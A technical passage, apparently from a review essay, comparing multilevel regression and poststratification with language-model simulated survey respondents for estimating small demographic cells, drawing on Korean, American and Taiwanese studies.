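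## What a language model would need in order to borrow strength

Borrowing strength requires parameters shared across cells, a weight on each cell's own data, and an estimate of the likely error. A language model that receives only a profile and a question has shared parameters but lacks the other two.

| | Multilevel model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Shifts for traits and combinations, estimated from the survey | Billions of parameters, fitted to text on every subject |
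| Weight on the cell's own respondents | Estimated from their number and the spread between cells | None, because the prompt contains no respondents |
| Stated uncertainty | An interval that widens as the cell gets smaller | None by default |

An analyst usually fits a multilevel model to one question at a time, so the model learns nothing about a new tax from people's answers about older ones. A language model's main attraction is that it uses the same parameters for every question and every group, so it can produce an estimate for Hispanic women over seventy on a question that no pollster has asked. But those parameters were trained to predict text, so the model may give similar estimates for two groups that people write about in similar words, even if the groups hold different opinions.

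The missing weight matters once there are some data. In the earlier pooling example, the estimate was 41 per cent when the cell had 30 respondents and 33 per cent when it had 300. A prompted model would give the same figure in both cases. A researcher can put survey results in the prompt, but the model has no explicit rule for how much weight to give them. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave four models five similar questions along with the survey's answers to them. On Pew questions, all four models did slightly worse than they did with the best prompt that had no examples, perhaps partly because they had to write their answers in a fixed format.

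The analyst could set the weight outside the language model, by using the simulated figure as the prediction in the pooling formula. If such figures were typically off by 20 points, the between-cell variance would be 0.2² = 0.04, and the prediction would count for as much as about five respondents (0.21/0.04), compared with 84 for a prediction typically off by 5 points. The analyst needs survey data from many cells to find out how far off the simulated figures are.

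Repeating a simulation does not reveal how far its results are from the truth. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) simulated the 2020 American presidential election ten times with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using 5,441 simulated respondents each time. Joe Biden's share averaged 57.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the runs. His share among the real survey participants was 58.9 per cent, about three standard deviations higher. Simulating more respondents would have made the runs agree more closely without bringing them nearer to the real figure.

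### Sampling any population from one model

Argyle and colleagues argued that a model can be useful even though the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the population. Suppose the model has learned how people with each full profile vote. A researcher can then take profiles from a representative survey, obtain the model's answer for each one, and add up:

candidate's share = sum over profiles of (profile's share of the population × probability of that vote given the profile).

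This is poststratification with a language model in place of the regression. If the model's probabilities are right for every profile, the method works for any population whose profiles are known, including a single cell. Argyle and colleagues stated this condition and said researchers must check it for the subject and groups they want to study.

GPT-3's simulated totals were fairly close to the survey's. It gave the Republican candidate 39.1 per cent in 2012, compared with 40.4 per cent among participants. The figures were 43.2 and 47.7 per cent in 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 per cent in 2020. But a total can be right even when the probabilities for individual profiles are wrong, because errors in different cells can cancel out.

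Sun and colleagues gave simulated voters eight traits, each drawn separately, so a simulated conservative was as likely to be a Democrat as a simulated liberal was. Biden's simulated share averaged 57.4 per cent with these scrambled profiles, closer to the real 58.9 per cent than the 55.6 per cent produced with the participants' real profiles. A close match to the total is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers for each profile are right.

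The simulated answers within each party were too extreme. Biden received 99.96 per cent of the vote among simulated Democrats, and Donald Trump 99.22 per cent among simulated Republicans. Sun and colleagues suggest that interactions among the eight traits produced the accurate total. Relying on party alone could also produce it, because when nearly everyone votes with their party, each candidate's share of the vote is close to his party's share of the sample. The method matched the survey's total on only one of ten further questions on other subjects.

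High agreement within a group can be misleading too. For the 2012 election, GPT-3's predictions matched the reported votes of 97 per cent of Black participants. But Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31. Argyle and colleagues caution that such measures are unreliable when nearly everyone votes the same way. But for the same reason, we can learn little from the 97 per cent figure about how well GPT-3 predicts the votes of Black Republicans, since predicting a Democratic vote for every Black participant would have matched almost as many votes.

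Argyle and colleagues also found some evidence that GPT-3 combined traits. After they removed party and ideology from the profiles, the remaining eight traits together predicted votes better than any single trait. Adding up separate effects would also produce this result, so it does not test interactions. In another study, they measured how strongly each trait in a profile was associated with each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated associations differed from the human ones by only 0.026 on average. But each association involves only one trait and one answer, and many different sets of cells can produce the same associations.

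### Correct one-way tables, different cells

A one-way table gives the answers to a question by one trait at a time. Suppose a population consists of 1,000 adults, and the number who support a policy in each cell is one of the following:

| Cell | People | Supporters, version A | Supporters, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Republicans | 450 | 90 (20%) | 78 (17%) |
| White Democrats | 400 | 280 (70%) | 292 (73%) |
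| Black Republicans | 20 | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| Black Democrats | 130 | 104 (80%) | 92 (71%) |

Both versions have the same one-way tables and the same national total, 47.8 per cent. Support is 44 per cent among white adults, 72 per cent among Black adults, 20 per cent among Republicans and 72 per cent among Democrats. Yet support among Black Republicans is 20 per cent in version A and 80 per cent in version B, while no other cell differs by more than 9 points. The one-way tables are compatible with any number of Black Republican supporters from 0 to 20, so they cannot narrow the estimate for this cell on their own.

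To get an estimate from the tables, the analyst has to assume how the traits combine. If the effects of race and party add up on the percentage scale, support among Black Republicans is 28 per cent. That is a sensible estimate, since real opinion is usually close to additive, but in version B it is 52 points too low. A language model that had learned only these tables would also need a rule for combining them, and prompted models' answers usually follow the effect of one trait more closely than the sum of two.

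Interviews with ten Black Republicans would usually be enough to distinguish version A from version B. A multilevel model can use those ten answers, although it might pull its estimate strongly toward the additive prediction. Without them, it is missing the same information as the language model.

### What text could teach about a cell

Besides one-way tables, training text can contain direct evidence about a cell, such as a passage about policing whose writer mentions being Black and a Republican. A model might learn an interaction from many such texts, particularly for combinations that people often discuss.

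Such evidence is probably scarce and unrepresentative. Suh and colleagues note that training text rarely links an opinion explicitly to a group and over-represents some populations. Few writers state their age, income, religion and party together. People are also more likely to mention an identity when it supports their argument or makes their opinion surprising, so those who write as Black Republicans may be more politically active than other Black Republicans. As with polls, collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this bias. Much of the training text about a small group also comes from people outside it.

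Published survey results are more representative, but most tables, including those for the Pew questions, break answers down by one trait at a time. So a model may have good evidence about many main effects but little about most interactions.

### Groups whose answers are nearly even

A model can also appear to represent a group well without having learned anything about it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. The models tended to favour the option labelled A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models without instruction tuning gave almost equal probability to each answer on every question, even when asked whether a person had given birth in the past year,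 which most people have not. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that always answers 50–50 will be 2 points off for a group that divides 52–48 and 30 points off for a group that divides 80–20, so it will seem to represent the first group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in Pew's opinion surveys. An earlier study had concluded that untuned models best represented people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and that models in general represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Compared with other groups of the same kind, such as other income or age groups, the well-represented groups had the most evenly divided answers and the poorly represented groups had the least.

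The main prompts contained no demographic profile, so these results concern a model's default answers and do not show that profiles have no effect. They do show why a test on subgroups should include an even split as a baseline. In Suh and colleagues' tests on Pew questions, an even split had an average error of 0.178. Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, was barely better at 0.173 when prompted with the group's name, while the much larger Llama-3-70B had an error of 0.138. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of simulated behaviour, also measures accuracy against an even split. Models did worse on this measure when simulating specific demographic groups, though the decline would probably be smaller on typical questions, because the test used the questions on which groups differed most.

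### Training on survey answers

Suh and colleagues tried to supply the missing evidence by fine-tuning a language model, or training it further, on answers to 3,229 Pew questions from 22 groups. Each group was defined by one trait, such as Hispanic people, Republicans or residents of the South. For each question and group, the model assigned probabilities to the answer options, and training adjusted its parameters to bring these closer to how the group actually answered. Survey answers from one group could then improve the predictions for others, as they do in a multilevel model.

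The researchers measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted answers would have to move along an ordered scale to match the real ones, so a move from "very likely" to "very unlikely" counts more than a move to "somewhat likely". On Pew questions kept out of the training data, fine-tuning reduced Llama-3-70B's error from 0.138 to 0.094. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, the error fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Resampling the survey's own respondents gave an error of about 0.03, so the fine-tuned model could still improve considerably.

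They also tested four age groups, although the training data contained no age groups. For these, fine-tuning closed an average of 45 per cent of the gap between the error of the prompted Llama-2-7B and the resampling error, compared with 47 per cent for the 22 trained groups. This suggests that the benefit extends to new groups, but part of it may come from learning how survey answers are usually distributed, which would help with every group.

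A further check provides better evidence that the model learned about differences between groups. In the survey, people with similar amounts of education give similar answers. The fine-tuned model's predictions, unlike the original model's, showed much the same pattern across six levels of education, although only two education groups were in the training data. This pattern resembles the structured prior of Gao and colleagues, in which the estimate for each age group draws on those for neighbouring groups.

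The unseen groups in these tests were again defined by one trait, and Suh and colleagues list intersections of identities among the open questions. A model could fit the one-way tables for all 22 groups perfectly and still be wrong about Black Republicans, as in versions A and B. The researchers say that data for finer groups are available, so one could test this directly by training a model on some pairs of traits and checking its predictions for others. Including pairs would also add training examples, and the results were still improving as the data increased. However, the researchers extrapolate that reducing one model's error from 0.096 to 0.07 would take about 25 times as much data.

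Fine-tuning also leaves out the pooling weight. Suh and colleagues gave every group the same number of training examples, however many respondents it had. Muslims made up 0.7 per cent of one Pew round, which would be about 18 people in a round of 2,500. An answer distribution from those 18 would count as much in training as one from about 1,000 Protestants. Training on thousands of questions averages out some of the noise, but many of the rounds include the same panel members, so their peculiarities do not average out.

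### Tuning on a small pilot

Most pollsters don't have thousands of past questions on their subject, but they may be able to run a small pilot survey. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested how much a model can learn from one. They used a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They treated 74 of the respondents as the pilot and tested the model's simulations against the other 1,392.

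They gave each person a score for discernment, which was the person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. They calculated how strongly 12 traits, such as age, political orientation and faith in intuition, were correlated with this score. They compared the 12 correlations in the simulated data with those in the real data using a concordance coefficient, for which 1 means an exact match.

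Qwen3-8B, a small open model, achieved the best concordance, 0.85 (95 per cent interval 0.76 to 0.89), when fine-tuned on the pilot with an added component that chose among the fixed answers. The same model scored 0.60 when tuned to write its answer as text. An untuned model that received one claim at a time, and no pilot data, scored 0.80 (0.71 to 0.85), so the advantage of tuning is uncertain on this measure. The tuned model was clearly better at reproducing the spread of people's scores. Adding five pilot respondents to the one-claim prompt lowered the concordance from 0.80 to 0.61.

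The tuned model did less well within some groups:

| Political orientation | People in the test | Concordance | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 812 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Liberal | 365 | 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.85 |
| Conservative | 215 | 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.65 |

If conservatives made up the same share of the pilot as of the test sample, the model learned from only about 11 of them. That might explain the weak result, but so might noise in the comparison. With 215 people, each real correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so even a perfect simulation would score below 1. The intervals for liberals and conservatives overlap, and they do not account for variation between pilot samples or training runs, because the study had only one pilot and one training run. Choi and colleagues call the differences between groups suggestive. They did not test combinations of traits,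 and a pilot of 74 would often include nobody with a given combination.

They also tried a correction that includes a weight learned from real answers. For each claim,

estimate = pilot average + λ × (simulated average for the others − simulated average for the pilot).

Here λ depends on how well the simulated answers track the real ones within the pilot. If the simulated answers do not track the real ones at all, λ is zero and the estimate is the pilot's own average. This method partly resembles partial pooling, but it uses one weight per claim for the whole population. Estimating a separate weight for a cell would require enough pilot members from that cell.

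The correction helped when the simulation was badly off. With the simplest prompt, it raised the average rating of false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the real average of 2.04. But all four prompts gave corrected averages of 2.11 or 2.12, even though their uncorrected averages ranged from 1.77 to 2.06. The corrected estimates therefore seem to come almost entirely from the 74 real people. The method is also poorly suited to models fine-tuned on the same pilot. If a model has memorised the pilot's answers, its errors there are close to zero and can't be used to estimate its errors for other people.

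### Interviews and earlier answers

Another approach is to give the model much more information about each person. Park and colleagues tested this on questions from the General Social Survey, using participants' two-hour interviews and survey answers. Simulations given only demographic traits matched the participant's answer 60.4 per cent of the time, hardly better than always choosing the sample's most common answer (59.3 per cent). Interviews raised this to 69.4 per cent, and interviews combined with survey answers raised it to 72.8 per cent. When participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time.

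Fine-tuning on other participants' answers did not make up for a lack of personal information. A smaller open model reached 75.2 per cent with interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2 per cent with demographic traits.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey after Taiwan's 2024 election. The researchers predicted 14 answers from each respondent's demographic traits and 28 other answers. Choosing the most common answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time, and a regression on demographic traits alone was right 47.0 per cent. The best of three language models reached 52.1 per cent using the 28 answers. A random forest trained on other respondents reached 58.3 per cent with the same information. The gap was largest on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, where the language models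 averaged 23.3 per cent and the random forest 56.1. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models evasive on this question.

Demographic groups can hold different opinions despite the weak results for demographic traits. If 55 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women support a policy, the best guess for every individual is "support", so knowing a person's sex does not improve the guesses. A pollster would still want to know about the 10-point difference, so accuracy for individuals is a poor guide to accuracy for cells.

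Richer information mostly avoids the problem of small cells instead of solving it. It can help predict how people already interviewed would answer a new question, which could save a pollster from contacting them again, but it does not add people to the cell. Even if a model predicted the answers of 30 Black Republicans perfectly, the estimate for all Black Republicans would be as uncertain as a poll of 30 people. Park and colleagues' sample of 1,052 probably includes about a dozen Black Republicans at most. The census also has no counts of people by what they would say in an interview, so analysts cannot poststratify on that information. They would still have to pool the cell's predicted answers with those from other cells, as they would with real answers.

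## Partial pooling and simulated respondents compared on the same survey

To estimate a small cell, an analyst can pool real answers, simulate new ones, or combine the two. Most tests of simulated respondents have not compared them with the methods survey statisticians normally use. Kim made this comparison with the Korea Media Panel, an annual survey of the digital services Koreans use, which covered 8,675 people aged 10 and over in 2024. Crossing sex with seven age bands gives 14 cells, the smallest with fewer than 250 people. Kim treated each cell's share in the full survey as the truth, drew small samples from the survey, and measured how closely ten estimators recovered the 14 shares.

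### The simulated panel

The simulated answers came from an earlier study, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026). Kim and Cho drew about 8,000 fictional Koreans from a public NVIDIA collection. The personas' demographic traits match official statistics, and a language model wrote a short life story for each one. Two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE, each answered the questionnaire once for every persona. A full panel of Gemini's answers cost about $25.

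Both models ranked the services roughly in order of popularity but got many of the usage rates wrong. In 2024, 13.7 per cent of Koreans had used generative AI, while Gemini's answers implied about 40 per cent. Gemini underestimated short-video viewing, at 30 per cent instead of 70. The survey calls these videos an "OTT service", a term that Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's personas who watched short videos rose from 32 to 77 per cent.

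The average error per cell was 18.3 points with Gemini and 15.1 with EXAONE. Giving every cell the overall average would have given an error of only 11.6 points, so the simulated differences between cells made the estimates less accurate overall. Gemini exaggerated how much the use of most services falls with age. EXAONE's errors depended less on age and more on the service. With only sex and age in the prompt, both models were off by about 22 points, so including the life stories helped.

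These figures may understate how accurate simulation can be, because each persona gave only one answer per question. In other studies, this method has been less accurate than asking the model for a distribution of answers.

### How the comparison worked

Kim drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and ran every estimator on the same samples. In one version, any cell could contain respondents. In another, Kim removed one cell's respondents, predicted that cell from the other 13, and repeated this for each cell. In a third, Kim fitted the estimators to 2024 data and tested them on the 2025 survey.

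Kim preregistered the comparison, recording the estimators, the error measure and the decision rule before running it. One estimator counted as better than another only if the central 95 per cent of the 200 differences in error lay on one side of zero, which in practice meant it had to have the lower error in at least 97.5 per cent of the samples. Kim had already analysed the same survey and run a pilot with 100 respondents, so the predictions were not made blind.

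The model that Kim calls MRP is a multilevel regression with no poststratification step:

log-odds of use = α + β(sex) + u(age band).

It partially pools the seven age shifts and has no interaction between sex and age. The main results cover six services because two of the estimators use the 2023 survey, which had no questions about generative AI or short videos.

### Cells with some respondents

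The table shows the average error in percentage points when Kim did not remove any cell.

| Estimator | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average for every cell | 13.00 | 12.21 | 11.73 | 11.44 | 11.30 |
| Each cell's own sample | 13.04 | 10.89 | 8.67 | 6.54 | 4.71 |
| MRP | 8.76 | 6.48 | 4.93 | 3.79 | 3.02 |
| Simulated rate as a fixed prior (EXAONE) | 10.27 | 7.79 | 6.01 | 4.62 | 3.56 |
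| Simulated rate with a correction (EXAONE) | 8.66 | 7.98 | 7.41 | 6.97 | 6.76 |

With 100 respondents, MRP was as accurate as the cells' own averages would be with about 384. MRP was still clearly more accurate than those averages at 800 respondents, although Kim had predicted that they would match it between 200 and 400.

The corrected simulation was as accurate as MRP with 50 respondents but improved very little with more. With 800 respondents, it was about as accurate as the cells' own averages from a sample of 350. The correction removes errors that are linear in age, and the estimate gives no separate weight to the cell's own respondents, so any other error remains however large the survey is.

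When the new sample was small, the 2023 survey gave the most accurate estimates. Its unchanged figures had an error of 3.67 points, and MRP needed more than 400 new respondents to match that. But the 2023 survey had 9,699 respondents. When Kim reduced it to the same size as the new sample, MRP was more accurate at every size. A pollster who already has a large recent survey should still use it, since it adds no cost.

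Kim also built a stronger multilevel model, which shares information between neighbouring age bands and adds an interaction between sex and age. In cells that had respondents, it never beat the basic model by a full point. This is consistent with the small gains Goplerud found from interaction terms, although Kim did not test the two changes separately.

### Why a fixed prior learns nothing about an empty cell

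One way to use a simulation is to treat its figure for a cell as the prediction in the pooling formula. If y of the n respondents in a cell use a service, the estimate is

estimate = (y + pκ)/(n + κ),

where p is the simulated rate and κ is the number of respondents it counts for.

In a cell without respondents, y and n are both zero, and the estimate becomes

pκ/κ = p.

The estimate is therefore the raw simulated rate, regardless of κ or how many people the survey reaches in other cells. Data from those cells can change κ and, with it, the stated uncertainty. In Kim's test, the average error for removed cells was 14.42 points with 50 respondents and 14.43 with 800.

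The same thing happens with any source used as a fixed prior. When Kim used the 2023 survey this way, the error for removed cells stayed at 3.67 points for every sample size. That is harmless when the source is accurate, but a simulation that is off by 14 points needs correcting.

MRP is also Bayesian, but it does not have this problem, because it estimates the prediction for an empty cell from the other cells.

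### Estimating the simulation's error and subtracting it

Another approach is to measure the simulation's error in the cells that have respondents and assume that the error follows a pattern. Suppose the simulated rate is 10 points too high for people in their twenties, correct for people in their forties and 10 points too low for people in their sixties. A straight line through these errors puts the simulated rate 5 points too low for people in their fifties. If the simulated rate for women in their fifties is 55 per cent, the corrected estimate is 60 per cent, even if the survey reached no women of that age.

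Unlike the fixed prior, this method improves with more data from other cells. These are the average errors for removed cells:

| Estimator | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average of the other cells | 13.70 | 12.96 | 12.48 | 12.23 | 12.09 |
| Simulated rate as a fixed prior (EXAONE) | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.43 |
| Simulated rate with a correction (EXAONE) | 9.52 | 8.88 | 8.40 | 8.05 | 7.88 |
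| MRP | 11.09 | 8.74 | 6.86 | 5.50 | 4.59 |

Kim's main prediction was that simulated respondents would do better than conventional models in removed cells. The simulation did better in 10 of 40 comparisons, the conventional models did better in 22, and 8 were unclear. All ten of the simulation's wins were against a model that ignores age and sex and can only pull an empty cell's estimate towards one overall average, and none was against MRP.

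With 50 respondents, the corrected EXAONE panel had a lower error than MRP in 92.5 per cent of the samples, by an average of 1.56 points. Kim counted this result as unclear because it did not meet the 97.5 per cent standard, but the average difference was about 20 times its standard error, so the simulation did help on average at that size. The advantage disappeared at 100 respondents, and MRP was clearly better from 400. Against the stronger multilevel model, the corrected panel's lead at 50 respondents was only about 0.3 points.

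Kim's correction used a straight line in age, but Kim and Cho had found that a curve works much better on the same panel. With 2,598 real respondents and all eight services, the straight line left an average error of 8.3 points for Gemini and 6.7 for EXAONE, compared with 5.0 and 4.5 for the curve. Kim and Cho also compared their best correction with a simple pooling method that used only real answers. The corrected panel was ahead by 1.4 points (Gemini) and 2.3 points (EXAONE) with about 80 real respondents, and by less than half a point with about 250. With 860, pooling was ahead for both models. These figures suggest that the curve would have improved the simulation's results in Kim's comparison, but probably without changing the result for larger samples.

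Correcting an accurate source can make it less accurate, because the sample used to estimate the error is noisy. When Kim applied the same correction to the 2023 survey, the error for removed cells rose from 3.67 to 5.60 points with 100 respondents, but fell to 3.27 with 800.

### Simulated rates as a predictor in the multilevel model

After seeing these results, Kim tried a hybrid that keeps the multilevel model and adds the simulated rates as a predictor:

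log-odds of use = α + β(sex) + u(age band) + γ × (cell's simulated log-odds − average simulated log-odds).

The model estimates γ from the real answers. If the simulated rates do not help explain how cells differ, γ will be close to zero and the hybrid will be almost the same as MRP. Fay and Herriot similarly used housing values and tax records to help predict income in small places.

A set of rates can be badly wrong and still be a good predictor. Suppose the simulated rates in four cells are 90, 70, 40 and 20 per cent, while the real rates are 95, 88, 75 and 60. The simulated figures are too low by an average of about 25 points. But in log-odds, the real rates follow them closely:

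real log-odds = 1.39 + 0.7 × simulated log-odds.

If the survey reached nobody in the third cell, the other three would be enough to estimate this line. A simulated rate of 40 per cent is −0.41 in log-odds, so the line gives 1.39 − 0.7 × 0.41 = 1.10, or 75 per cent. A fixed prior would give 40 per cent. The example leaves out sampling noise and the shifts for sex and age, so the improvement in practice is much smaller.

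The table shows the average errors for removed cells. Some figures for the hybrids and the stronger MRP are calculated from the differences Kim reports.

| Estimator | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | 11.09 | 8.74 | 6.86 | 5.50 | 4.59 |
| Stronger MRP, no simulation | 9.86 | 7.72 | 6.12 | 4.99 | 4.20 |
| Hybrid with EXAONE | 10.26 | 8.24 | 6.58 | 5.34 | 4.46 |
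| Hybrid with Gemini | 8.33 | 6.65 | 5.38 | 4.40 | 3.66 |

With Gemini's rates, the hybrid improved on the basic MRP by 2.75 points at 50 respondents and 0.93 at 800, and the improvement met Kim's standard at every sample size. With EXAONE's rates, the improvement was less than a point and met the standard only at 50 and 100 respondents. In cells that had respondents, the Gemini hybrid was clearly better only at a sample size of 50.

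Gemini was the better predictor even though its corrected estimates were slightly worse than EXAONE's. Kim attributes this to the hybrid using the pattern across cells and ignoring the overall level. The earlier study found that Gemini exaggerated the differences between young and old, which may also have helped, because γ can shrink exaggerated differences but cannot create missing ones.

With 50 respondents, the Gemini hybrid beat the weaker MRP by 2.75 points and the stronger MRP by 1.53, so roughly half of its gain was available without a language model. The gains from strengthening the MRP and from adding the language model probably overlap, since both changes help estimate how use varies with age when each age band has only about seven respondents.

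The hybrid could also help estimate an interaction. An empty cell gives MRP no data on how sex and age interact there, but the simulated rates might show that older women use a service less than the separate effects of age and sex suggest. Kim's results do not show whether this happened, because γ applies to the simulated rates as a whole, including the main effects. A test could split those rates into an additive part and an interaction part and estimate a separate coefficient for each.

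Kim designed the hybrid after the main comparison, so its success needs to be confirmed on another survey. The reported gains also cover only the six services in the 2023 survey. Simulated answers would be most useful for new questions with no earlier data, but both models were far off on generative AI, and Gemini was even further off on short videos.

### Limits of the Korean comparison

These results all come from one survey in one country, and they concern the use of digital services rather than opinions or values. The differences between age groups are large, which gives MRP a strong pattern to fit. The cells cross only two variables, and none is a rare combination like Black Republicans. Kim also removed only one cell at a time, so the sample could still include people of the same age and the other sex. Removing a whole age band would be a harder test and might change how the methods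 rank.

The simulated panel's teenagers were all 19, because it had no younger personas, while the survey's were 10 to 19. The panel's estimate for teenagers was 7.5 points from the answers of the survey's 19-year-olds, of whom there were only 75, and 11.8 points from those of all its teenagers. When Kim left out the two teenage cells, the corrected EXAONE panel was clearly better than the basic MRP at 50 respondents, by 2.50 points, but not clearly better than the stronger version.

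Every method that reported its uncertainty understated it. MRP's 95 per cent intervals contained the true share 86 per cent of the time with 50 respondents and 82 per cent with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not remove the errors caused by the model's assumptions. In the test on the following year's survey, the figure fell from 69 to 52 per cent. The hybrids' intervals contained the true share between 80 and 89 per cent of the time when no cell was missing.

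Part of the shortfall may arise because Kim fitted MRP to unweighted answers but compared its estimates with weighted shares. The weighted and unweighted shares differed by an average of 2 points per cell. The intervals also did worst where nearly everyone or almost no one used a service.

Some errors were much larger than the average. With 50 respondents and one cell removed, MRP's worst cell was off by 49.5 points on average, compared with 42.4 for the fixed simulated prior. An unlucky sample cannot make a fixed prior's estimate extreme, but the estimate could be just as wrong if the simulation were wrong.

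### Putting simulated respondents through MRP

Researchers can also treat simulated answers as an ordinary survey and adjust them with MRP. Andrew Gordon and colleagues at Prolific, an online survey platform, tried this with a politically representative sample of 996 Americans. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating each participant from a demographic profile produced about three times as much error as asking the model once for the public's overall distribution. Asking for a distribution for each simulated participant instead of one answer reduced the error by 35 to 48 per cent, but MRP did not reduce the error that remained.

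This result is unsurprising because MRP adjusts for a sample with the wrong mix of people and reduces noise in small cells. If a model overstates support for a policy by 10 points in every cell, pooling the cells and applying any set of population weights still leaves an error of 10 points. Kim's hybrid can correct such an error because it uses real answers to set the level of support.

Prolific provides researchers with human participants, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its results agree with other studies about the advantage of asking for distributions. Gordon and colleagues also found that one of the worst methods for reproducing the distribution was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. A study that reports only how often a model picks the most popular answer could therefore make a poor simulation look good.

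### Corrections from a small human sample

Choi and colleagues tested a form of prediction-powered inference, a correction that adjusts the pilot's average by the simulated difference between the wider population and the pilot. Such corrections often add nothing for a small cell. If the prompt contains only the traits that define the cell, such as Black and Republican, the expected simulated answer is the same for everyone in it. Apart from chance, the simulated difference is then zero, and the estimate is the average of the few human respondents.

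The method can help if the profiles also include traits that vary within the cell, such as age and education, and those traits predict the real answers there. It still needs human respondents from the cell. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the guarantee covers only the corrected estimates, not the simulated answers, so if a researcher asks the same simulated people a follow-up question, their answers are uncorrected.

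Kim and Cho tested a correction that partially pools the simulation's errors across cells. Partial pooling without any simulated data was nearly as accurate. Adding the simulated panel improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and by at most 0.3 with Gemini.

### Reading what real people have written

A language model can also help by extracting survey data from what real people write, instead of simulating respondents. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) collected Twitter posts before the 2020 American election. A language model read each user's posts and filled in a survey record with the user's voting intention and traits such as age, sex and education. Cerina and Duch then used MRP to pool the records and weight the results to match the population. The model's labels agreed with those of human readers, and they report state estimates about as accurate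 as those of polling aggregators.

The posts provide new evidence from real people, which simulated respondents lack, and MRP provides the pooling weights. Twitter users are not a cross-section of voters, and searching for posts about candidates mostly finds people with strong views. Cerina and Duch therefore added a term to the regression to correct for this selection.

For the 2024 election, *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) automated the whole process with GPT-4o. Half of the search results came from queries about the candidates and half from queries about trending topics, to include people less interested in politics. The last of five polls published during the campaign used 1,054 users of X (formerly Twitter) and predicted the correct winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.). The model's training had ended in October 2023, so this was a real forecast. But repeating the 2020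 result everywhere would have been right in 45 of the 51, and the prompts included each state's 2020 results. The evidence for what the users' posts added therefore comes mainly from a few close states and from the estimated vote shares.

Neither study shows whether the method works for combinations of demographic traits. Cerina and Duch's regression has shifts for age, sex, race, education, income and past vote, but none for pairs of these traits. Its population table has 117,844 cells, some with an estimated population of less than one person, so the estimate for a small demographic cell comes almost entirely from adding the shifts for its individual traits.

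The labelling step could also remove rare combinations of traits before the MRP regression. PoSSUM prompts the model to choose the most likely category for each trait. Suppose 100 Black users post nothing about politics, and 10 of them intend to vote Republican. If the model's only evidence is that most Black Americans vote Democratic, the most likely label for all 100 is "Democrat". The poll would then record no Republicans in this group, although it had collected posts from ten. The model could instead return a probability for each category for use in the regression, which would preserve the expected number of Republicans. But this would not show which users they were, so the poll would still provide little information about how Black Republicans differ from other Republicans.
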